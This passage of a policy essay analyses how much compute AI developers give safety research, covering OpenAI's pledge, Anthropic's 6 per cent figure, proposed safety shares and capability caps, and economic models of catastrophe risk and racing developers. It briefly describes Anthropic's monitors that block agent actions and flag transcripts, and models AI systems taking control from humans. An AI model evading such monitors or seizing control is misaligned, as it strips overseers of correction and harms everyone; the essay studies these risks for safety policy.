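The pledge amounted to very roughly 9,600 H100e. That is a fifth of the 48,000 or so that OpenAI would have had in July 2023 if its fleet had been quadrupling every year before it reached 384,000 at the end of 2024. The pledged chips would have been a huge amount for 25 people at the time, about 380 H100e each. By the end of 2025, the same 9,600 would have been only 0.55 per cent of OpenAI's fleet, and roughly a quarter of the 36,000 H100e that Anthropic's safety researchers may have had.

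### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The estimate of 36,000 depends on Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research compute, which the company published on 17 September 2026. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic measured compute it had already used, in the week of 13 to 20 July, whereas OpenAI had promised a percentage in advance.

The denominator excludes the chips that serve customers, so if research took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work took about 3 per cent of the total. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's pledge, which referred to "compute we've secured" and did not distinguish between research and customer use.

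Anthropic warned that safety research's share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. This is reasonable, since a researcher might spend a month designing a test that runs in an hour on eight chips, while one large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks. A company could have a fifth of its research staff working on safety and still report that safety research uses 6 per cent of its compute.

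The caution is also convenient for a company with a low figure, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety researchers had all the compute they wanted. OpenAI's team had a small share and was asking for more. A developer could help show whether its safety teams needed little compute or were refused it by publishing how much they requested as well as how much they used. A low share with few refused requests would suggest that the researchers needed little, at least for the projects they thought worth proposing.

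Agents may also make safety research more compute-intensive. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An agent that does a researcher's work uses compute instead of the researcher's time. If safety teams rely on agents as much as other teams do, they will need more compute even if their experiments stay the same size.

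Monitoring AI agents raises the same classification problem as screening customers' requests. Anthropic has a system that checks its agents' actions before they happen. In an August analysis of more than a billion of these checks, the system had blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. If a developer counted this monitoring as safety research, its safety share would rise whenever it ran more agents, including agents that were improving the next model.

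A single week is also a short sample. In the earlier estimate, 36,000 of Anthropic's 600,000 research H100e are for safety. If the company rented another 200,000 for a large training run, the safety share would fall from 6 to 4.5 per cent even though the amount of safety compute stayed the same. The share would recover when the run ended and Anthropic gave up the extra chips. An average over a quarter or a year would be more informative, and so would publishing the absolute amount of safety compute next to the percentage.

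### Proposals for a third or a quarter

Some people outside the companies want much higher shares. In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their main reason was the imbalance in current effort, as they estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

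That imbalance is a good argument for spending more on safety, but not for one-third specifically. The share of publications is also a poor guide to the share of spending, because companies publish little of their most expensive work. And because the proposal concerns budgets, which include salaries, a developer could meet it without giving safety a third of its compute. Suppose a developer spends 60 per cent of its research budget on compute and 40 per cent on everything else. If it gave safety a third of the budget, with 20 points for staff and 13 for compute, safety would have about 22 per cent of the research compute. That flexibility may be an advantage if people are scarcer than compute, but it makes the target a weak guarantee of compute.

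The newest proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), derives its figure more explicitly. Posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 19 November, it calls for companies to commit 25 per cent of compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The share would rise further as models improved.

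The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power. By ptd's lower-bound estimate, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and 25 is the midpoint. The analogy is loose because a plant's safety spending goes to protecting that plant with equipment engineers already know how to build, such as containment and emergency cooling. The closest equivalent in AI is the monitors and classifiers that run alongside a model. A safety research budget instead funds the search for methods that do not exist yet, which could need a smaller share than a nuclear plant's safety equipment, or a much larger one.

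The score of 205 rests on a comparison of disasters. ptd takes the worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, to have caused $700 billion in damage, and the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, to have caused $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. ptd then assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points, since 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that AI agents could complete. With damage of *D* billion dollars from the hack, a Chernobyl-sized AI disaster becomes possible at a score of

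169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ *D*).

This gives 203 if *D* is 6 and 208 if *D* is 3. The middle value, $4.5 billion, gives 205.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling assumption, which ptd admits is heavily simplified. The threshold would be 191 if danger doubled every 3 points and 242 if it doubled every 10. The comparison doesn't show that an agent able to work twice as long can do twice as much damage. One hack is also weak evidence for a trend, and its cost depended on Binance's security as well as on AI capabilities.

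Even if the threshold is right, it leaves little time. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks at a score of about 210, which ptd assumes is only one more doubling of danger. Safety research that receives its compute only at 205 may produce results too late. ptd concedes that the demand is weaker than plans to limit research compute directly, but argues that companies might accept it and that their acceptance would set a precedent for stricter measures. A commitment that increased in steps from today's level would set the same precedent sooner. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot of this kind, with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 per cent.

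ptd's rising share does improve on a constant percentage in one respect. The AI Futures Project argues that a fixed allocation gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help more with alignment. Linking the share to capability moves more of the effort to that later period. It also gives companies a reason to keep their measured scores down, and they may use a stronger model internally for months before the public sees its score. The trigger should therefore apply to internal models, with someone independent doing the testing.

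The table puts the proposed shares on a common denominator so that they are easier to compare. Its figures are based on an assumed split of a developer's compute, half for research and half for customers, except in the third row, which uses the AI Futures Project's own rule that leaves 30 per cent for research.

| Figure | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |
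| Bengio and colleagues, if compute follows the budget | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| AI Futures Project's eventual minimum | 83 per cent | 25 per cent |
| ptd, if 25 per cent refers to research compute | 25 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| ptd, if it refers to all compute | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

In a fleet of 1.2 million H100e, raising safety's share of research compute from 6 per cent to a third would increase its allocation from 36,000 H100e to 200,000. A quarter of all compute would be 300,000 H100e. Safety teams would need many more worthwhile experiments to use that much compute well.

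### Terms of an enforceable pledge

OpenAI's pledge failed as a public commitment largely because nobody could tell whether the company was keeping it at any given time. A better pledge would specify six terms in advance.

| Term | OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Superintelligence alignment | Projects that meet a published definition, with a rule for mixed training runs |
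| Denominator | Compute secured to date | All H100e-hours used in the period, or all those used for research |
| Period | Four years, with no schedule | Every quarter, with a minimum for each week |
| Growth | None | A new calculation each quarter from current compute |
| Priority | Not stated | Safety jobs keep their chips during a shortage |
| Checking | Not stated | An outside auditor with access to job records |

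The numerator is the hardest term to define, for the reasons that led Westover and Sheffield to limit their safety exemption to narrow activities. The company should at least commit to a definition when it makes the pledge, so that the scope can't widen from superintelligence alignment to all AI safety a year later.

Each choice of denominator has a drawback. A company that promises safety a share of its research compute can raise the percentage by reclassifying some of its other research. If Anthropic moved 100,000 of its 600,000 research H100e to a category for internal product use, its safety share would rise from 6 to 7.2 per cent with no change in safety work. A share of all compute is harder to manipulate this way, but the company must then expand safety research whenever it gains customers, even if its capability research has not grown. A developer could avoid much of the problem by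 publishing both percentages and committing to the share of all compute.

If the pledge is a share of current compute, safety research also has to grow as fast as the company's total compute. At fourfold annual growth, a constant share requires 41 per cent more safety compute every quarter. A team that can't hire or plan experiments that quickly will waste some of its compute or look for large jobs to use up the quota. The pledge could let the company donate unused hours to outside safety researchers, as the AI Futures Project would allow under its legal minimum. Those hours would then not go back to capability research when the company runs short of good safety projects.

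Priority would have mattered most to OpenAI's team, whose requests managers refused between quarterly budgets. A quarterly average alone would not have protected the team. A developer that promised 10 per cent over a 13-week quarter could give safety nothing for 11 weeks and 65 per cent for the last two, after a big training run had finished. Safety researchers would then have been unable to study that model during training. A weekly minimum prevents this. The developer should also state in its pledge whether a capability team can interrupt safety jobs, and whether those jobs run on current chips or only on old ones that no other team wants.

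Lifland's audited disclosures would supply the figures for checking the pledge, and the company could state in the pledge what happens if it falls short. For example, it could have to make up the shortfall in the next quarter, measured as a share of that quarter's compute. If the shortfall were fixed in GPU-hours instead, the company would benefit from delay, because with compute growing fourfold a year, the shortfall would shrink by 29 per cent relative to the company's total in three months.

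## Moving compute out of capability research under audited disclosure

A safety share guarantees a minimum of compute for safety research and lets the developer spend the rest on capability research. Dean and Larsen's plan of November 2026 instead sets a maximum for capability research. It combines a cap on the share of compute that a company may use for this research with verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), the audited reports that Lifland had proposed a week earlier. The aim is "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Dean and Larsen answer this by expressing the cap as a percentage that an auditor can check.

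### From job logs to a published figure

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, Dean and Larsen want the log to list the owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code, the data, and pointers to any AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it lists the account, the model and the amount of text. It also records whether the text will be used in training, and includes the conversation itself unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

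The company then converts all its chip-hours to one unit. Dean and Larsen's sample log contains a research job that used 96,000 GB200 chip-hours. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100e per GB200, that is about 243,000 H100e-hours. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run around 1,660 jobs of that size in two weeks, and most research jobs are probably far smaller. People could not sort them all by hand, which is why the classifiers are a mix of AI and humans.

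The classifiers separate capability research from everything else, and they count mixed work as capability research. Compute that the company's own staff and agents use to run its models counts toward whichever purpose it serves. Spare chips, broken chips and new racks not yet in use count as idle.

Next the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would start by putting all this in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. They want to move it as soon as possible to a place where misreporting brings real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that a chief executive and board facing that liability would check the numbers carefully to protect themselves.

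According to Lifland, the auditor must establish that the company used the visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute hidden elsewhere. Lifland considers this check essential and publication only desirable. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at around 6 per cent.

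### Where the freed compute goes

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an invented company, before and after.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Serving customers | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
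| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

The third row counts towards capabilities, so the capability total falls from 66 to 20 per cent. The 1 per cent in that row is the capability total minus capability research after the change. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to other research. Customers therefore get about 70 per cent of the freed compute, and safety research gets at most 15 per cent.

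The illustration's figures result from increasing the shares for customers, classifiers and other research in the same proportion, by a factor of about 2.7. Safety research ends up with a small share because it started with one, and the figures don't seem to reflect a judgment about how much it is worth. A cap on capability research also doesn't require the company to follow this pattern, and the company could give all 46 points to customers.

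Even so, 7 percentage points of a fleet of 1.2 million H100e is 84,000 H100e, more than 40 times what NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers would supply at November's price. Other research would rise from 6 per cent of the company's research compute (the same as Anthropic's figure for safety in July) to 37 per cent. A company could guarantee this by adding a minimum for safety research to the cap, like the one in the AI Futures Project's earlier plan.

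### About a year of delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The estimate assumes that the cap stays at 15 per cent and that companies obey it. Its least certain part is the model of how research turns compute into better AI. Models of this sort often treat progress as one unbroken training run. Developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which takes longer on fewer chips, so a cut might slow them somewhat more than these models predict.

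An equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough idea of the effect on software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in the form

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Cutting the capability total from 66 to 15 per cent leaves 23 per cent of the former compute. If labour stays the same, software progress falls to 0.23^0.45, or about half its former rate. But AI agents now do part of the labour, and they run on the same capped chips. If labour shrank as much as compute did, progress would fall to 23 per cent of its former rate.

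The slowdown would still be temporary, because a percentage cap grows with the fleet. If the company's total compute quadruples every year, 15 per cent of the total will exceed the original 66 per cent after

ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years.

Capability research would then have as much compute as before the cap, and would stay about 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been from then on. With threefold growth, the lag would be 16 months. These figures are close to Dean and Larsen's estimate, which may be partly luck because capabilities depend on more than compute. Still, the figures show why a cap of this kind gains a limited amount of time.

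Dean and Larsen think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking control from humans. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable, such as an international treaty. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Experiments and training runs

Making developers wait before each large training run would be a simpler way to slow AI than capping capability research, but Lifland argues that it would achieve much less, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the wait. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". If a developer learns during a delay how to train a model with half the compute, it can apply that discovery as soon as the delay ends, and capabilities may then jump. Another country could also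 steal the discovery in the meantime. A cap on capability research avoids much of this problem by limiting the experiments as well as the final run.

Recent evidence from Anthropic gives some support to limiting research compute. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli infers Anthropic's behaviour from its incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of the compute its researchers used, which VCAD would provide.

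In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff out of teams that advance the frontier (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to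 January*, 2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for this delay and for another measure Amodei supports, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one.

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
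| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
| 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The first three rows are medians from wide distributions, and the rows use different milestones, so only large differences between them are meaningful. All four estimates also come from one group of forecasters who favour caps. The estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic continued its other research during the six weeks, and the model counts mainly the time lost to the run itself. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

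Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival and barely change when anyone develops dangerous capabilities. The delay could also be worthwhile without postponing anything for long if Anthropic uses it to finish security work that it would otherwise have left until after training.

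Outsiders can't tell how chips are being used while pretraining is paused. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the compute for later stages of their training. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Fortnightly disclosures from November to January would show more directly whether the share of compute going to capability research had fallen.

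Amodei does not support a cap, and would rather have governments block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In August the AI Futures Project agreed that a well-run system based on risk would in principle be better than a constant percentage. But it worried that in practice companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a government could use a judgment call to punish a company it disliked. A cap applies to every company equally, and an improper exemption is easier to notice.

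Waiting periods are closer to caps in this respect, since both are simple numerical rules. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also favours limits on research compute over outright pauses, but proposes adjusting them over time so that more of the delay comes when capabilities are most dangerous.

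### Rivals at home and abroad

A developer that capped its research while its competitors did not would fall behind them. Dean and Larsen reply that audited figures would let competitors trust a company that says it is slowing down, which could encourage them to slow down too as evidence of danger grows. If a law later required a cap, companies would already have tested the procedure.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a way to limit the disadvantage of pausing first. A company would stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody joined it. Irving is less hopeful about agreements in which each company promises to pause if others do, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Regular compute disclosures would make that evidence clearer.

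Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any voluntary arrangement can work. Amodei has compared independent monitoring of AI companies to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Dean and Larsen's plan to attach liability to the disclosures addresses part of this criticism. A company would be liable for lying about its capability share, but one that truthfully reported breaking a voluntary cap would face only embarrassment. Making the cap binding would require a law.

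An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Catching up would take longer under a cap, since American companies would keep advancing. The Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It also argues that American developers' security is too weak to keep advanced models from Chinese spies, so if the United States raced ahead, China might soon have the same capabilities.

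Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on compute instead of months, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American developers used 15 per cent of their compute for capability research and Chinese developers used 66 per cent, the Americans would still have

(9 × 15) ÷ (1 × 66) ≈ 2

times as much for that purpose. This is reassuring only up to a point. Several American companies would share the larger amount, while China might pool its own, and the advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed. A two-to-one advantage also leaves little room for a stricter cap. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead could cover, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

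### Lost services and wrong labels

The effect on customers is mixed. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers receive 2.7 times as much compute, which would mean lower prices or fewer limits on use, and the company keeps earning revenue from its existing models. But customers would wait longer for better models. More access to today's models does little for someone whose problem they can't solve. Gan compares this drawback with that of taking the compute for safety research from customers.

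Classification errors matter more as the cap becomes stricter. Dean and Larsen accept an imprecise boundary so long as exempt work can't greatly improve a company's models, and readers could use the published error rate to judge how far to trust the total. If their 6 per cent means 6 per cent of the company's compute, a developer that reported using the full 15 per cent allowed for capability research could really be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent over the cap. Under the 5 per cent allowance in the AI Futures Project's August plan, the same error would bring capability research to 11 per cent, more than double the allowance.

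## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A developer that gives safety research more compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Dean and Larsen's cap takes it from capability research, while a minimum safety share leaves the choice to the developer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares how much each option reduces danger for a given loss of service to customers. In Gan's main scenario, customers should give up the compute. The answer changes if the developer already spends most of its compute on research, as Anthropic may, judging by its accounts for 2026.

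### Compute and the pace of capability

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over those 18 months. The shares of compute going to capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and serving customers (*i*) again add up to 1, with reference values of 50, 5 and 45 per cent.

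Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It advances at the rate

pace = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε.

*K* is the developer's total compute, so *xK* is the amount used for capability research. The function φ(*F*) is the productivity of research assisted by a model of capability *F*, and Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the period. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to compute, and is one half in the main scenario.

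If the developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent, the pace at a given date and capability falls to (1/2)^(1/2), or about 71 per cent of what it was. With a constant stock of compute, the developer would need 25.5 months instead of 18. But its compute keeps growing, so it has more chips in the later stages and finishes in month 22, about four months later than it would with a 50 per cent share.

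### Hazard, knowledge and lost services

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk has two parts. State hazard builds up with every month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, because the system has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger system. A developer that moves at half speed spends twice as long at each capability level, so it faces twice the state hazard there but the same step hazard.

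Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h*(*F*) is the state hazard at capability *F* before any protection, and *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. With 5 per cent of compute in safety research, *S* grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard about every eight months for a given capability and pace of capability growth. Half of this learning comes from models that developers have deployed and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so nearly tripling the share, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, speeds up learning by only 36 per cent.

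If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75 per cent. Three-quarters of that hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed developer crosses in the last three months.

A regulator in the model tries to minimise this probability within two limits. No level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, since a rival could catch up in about that time. Customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The value of services rises with the square root of customers' compute, so each further cut hurts them more than the last. Reducing their share of compute from 45 to 35.2 per cent reaches the 11.5 per cent limit and raises the safety share to 14.8 per cent.

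### What a percentage point costs

Suppose the regulator has made that change and considers moving one more percentage point of compute into safety research. Taking it from customers delays no new capability, while taking it from capability research makes the developer finish about three days later.

The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before models reach each level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. In Gan's scenario, the extra learning matters more than five times as much as the extra exposure. A point taken from research therefore removes 25 per cent more hazard than a point taken from customers.

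However, slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when that research ends. Gan assumes that the developer stops capability research at the end of the takeoff period. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of compute then rises from 45 to 95 per cent, so each day of delay is a large loss. The loss is smaller if the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, because their share stays at 45 per cent.

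| Source of one more point for safety research | Cut in cumulative hazard | Services lost, as a share of those in the takeoff period | Hazard cut per 1 per cent of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26 per cent | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11 per cent | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18 per cent | 0.035 |

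Taking compute from customers is as good as taking it from capability research if customers receive 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period. If they receive more than that, customers are the better source, and if they receive less, capability research should contribute too.

The assumption that capability research stops is doubtful. A developer that had just built AI better than any human expert might well use it for more research. Customers would then gain less from an early finish, which would strengthen the case for taking compute from capability research.

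### Spending early

In this scenario, the timing of safety compute matters more than its source. If customers give up a constant share throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If the developer can set a different share in each of 12 stages of capability, the chance falls to 51 per cent for the same loss of services. Under the best schedule, the developer puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at the start and returns to 5 per cent by the middle of the capability scale. Allowing the developer to cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

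A simpler schedule achieves most of the gain. If the developer puts 26 per cent of its compute into safety research until capability reaches 0.3, then goes back to 5 per cent, the risk falls to 52 per cent. At full speed, capability takes about 12 months to reach 0.3, so the early increase in safety research still lasts for two-thirds of the period.

Early research protects against all the hazard that follows. Customers also lose less, because they give up fewer chips running weaker models. A third reason to do the research early is more questionable. In the model, learning depends on the share of compute in safety research, not the amount, so researchers learn as much from a third of the fleet at the start as from a third of a fleet eight times larger at the end. That seems wrong for experiments that need large models. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of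 the amount, growth in compute would no longer favour early research, though the other reasons would remain.

By contrast, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that, for many of the assumptions it tries, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly. A late pause would let researchers study the dangerous systems themselves, which could make their work more productive. In Gan's model, shifting safety compute later relative to customers' compute could make sense only if the productivity of safety research rose more than threefold during the takeoff period. Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this productivity in terms of hazard.

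### How far the numbers depend on judgment

The 75 per cent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the same schedule reduces it to 14 per cent. In both cases cumulative hazard falls by nearly half. The 63.5 per cent threshold doesn't change, because it depends on how the two sources compare, not on the overall level of danger.

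The size of the reduction is less certain. The AI Futures Project also judged that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 40. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect and uses this assumption to calculate how productive safety research is. If that research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the risk at full speed would be 97.9 per cent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent would lower it only to 96.8. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would in itself increase the risk, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

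The main scenario also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period. If the final model remained hazardous after that, and only further safety research reduced the hazard, the same constant share would leave the risk above 99 per cent.

### When research should pay

The answer also depends on how much of the developer's compute already goes to capability research. Research has diminishing returns, so taking a percentage point from a large research share causes less delay than taking it from a small one. Once capability research uses more than 64 per cent of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip it released. Below 42 per cent, taking compute from customers sacrifices less, even if they could use none of those chips.

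Gan applies this test to Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. Other uses therefore accounted for at least 73 per cent in that half-year, above the 64 per cent at which the answer changes. Anthropic also states in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research rather than from customers whose use it already has to limit.

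The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but not strong. The 73 per cent includes free users, the company's own use of its models and safety research. If these came to more than 9 percentage points, capability research would be below 64 per cent. Safety research alone could account for about 4 of those points if its 6 per cent share of research compute in July was typical. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so a rule that suited one developer could be wrong for another.

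The choice also depends on how quickly the value customers get from compute rises as they use more. If it rises more slowly than the square root of compute, customers' losses grow quickly as compute is taken from them. If it rises with the fourth root, research should give up some compute whatever happens to the freed chips. Gan cites estimates that a 1 per cent fall in the price of model use raises demand by just over 1 per cent. Those estimates imply that returns diminish even faster than under a fourth root, which favours taking compute from research, although customers may respond more strongly to price over longer periods.

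A regulator willing to impose a larger loss on customers should also take compute from capability research. In the main scenario, once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 per cent of services, customers have so little compute left that taking more from research causes a smaller loss than taking more from them. At a permitted loss of 69 per cent, the best schedule that takes compute only from customers leaves the risk at 30 per cent, and one that also cuts research reduces it to 21 per cent.

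Gan chose the 11.5 per cent limit as a policy setting rather than deriving it from the value of safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person. The paper also finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most scenarios considered, even without counting future generations. Anyone who accepts Jones's valuation and a risk of 25 per cent would probably tolerate losing much more than 11.5 per cent of AI services over 18 months. Capability research would then have to give up some of the compute.

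*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a more drastic plan, in which the developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path, starting late. Because compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though it assumes safety research is less productive than in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of their services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. The 11.5 per cent limit is equivalent to only about 0.4 per cent of five-year services.

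### Competing developers

The model of customers and research has a single developer that obeys the regulator. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition among three developers, each of which chooses its own research share. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market, but it takes into account only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds for the industry.

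If a government requires all three developers to put 25 per cent of their compute into safety research, each raises its research share from 50 to 75 per cent and leaves nothing for customers. The risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. The single developer, with its research share held at 50 per cent, lowers the risk to 58 per cent with a safety share of 14.8 per cent.

This result probably exaggerates the problem, because Gan leaves out revenue from customers during the race. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon struggle to pay for its chips. But the direction is plausible, since a developer required to devote a minimum share of compute to safety can still take that compute, and more, from customers. A regulator who wants slower development therefore also has to limit the share for capability research. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House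 in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits but sets neither a safety minimum nor a research limit.

One developer acting alone achieves much less than a common limit. If it cut its research share almost to zero, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The industry's risk would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if the same limit applied to all three.

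*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first. Customers play no part, so anything a firm adds to safety slows it down. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. In a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect to lose from the arrival of human-level AI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race (UChicago Harris, 2026).

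Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider the effect of giving every firm more resources, which Gan's models leave out because compute in them grows at a fixed rate whatever the policy. In their model, more resources always bring human-level AI sooner. With few firms, they can still lower the risk because the firms spend part of the addition on safety, but with many firms they raise it. Subsidising compute for frontier developers could therefore improve safety in an industry with few firms and harm it in one with many.

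Faster safety research may not end a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their technology is ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. Two evenly matched firms can both pause while their technology is only slightly ahead, but they race once it is far ahead. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop the technology.

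## What more compute buys in safety research

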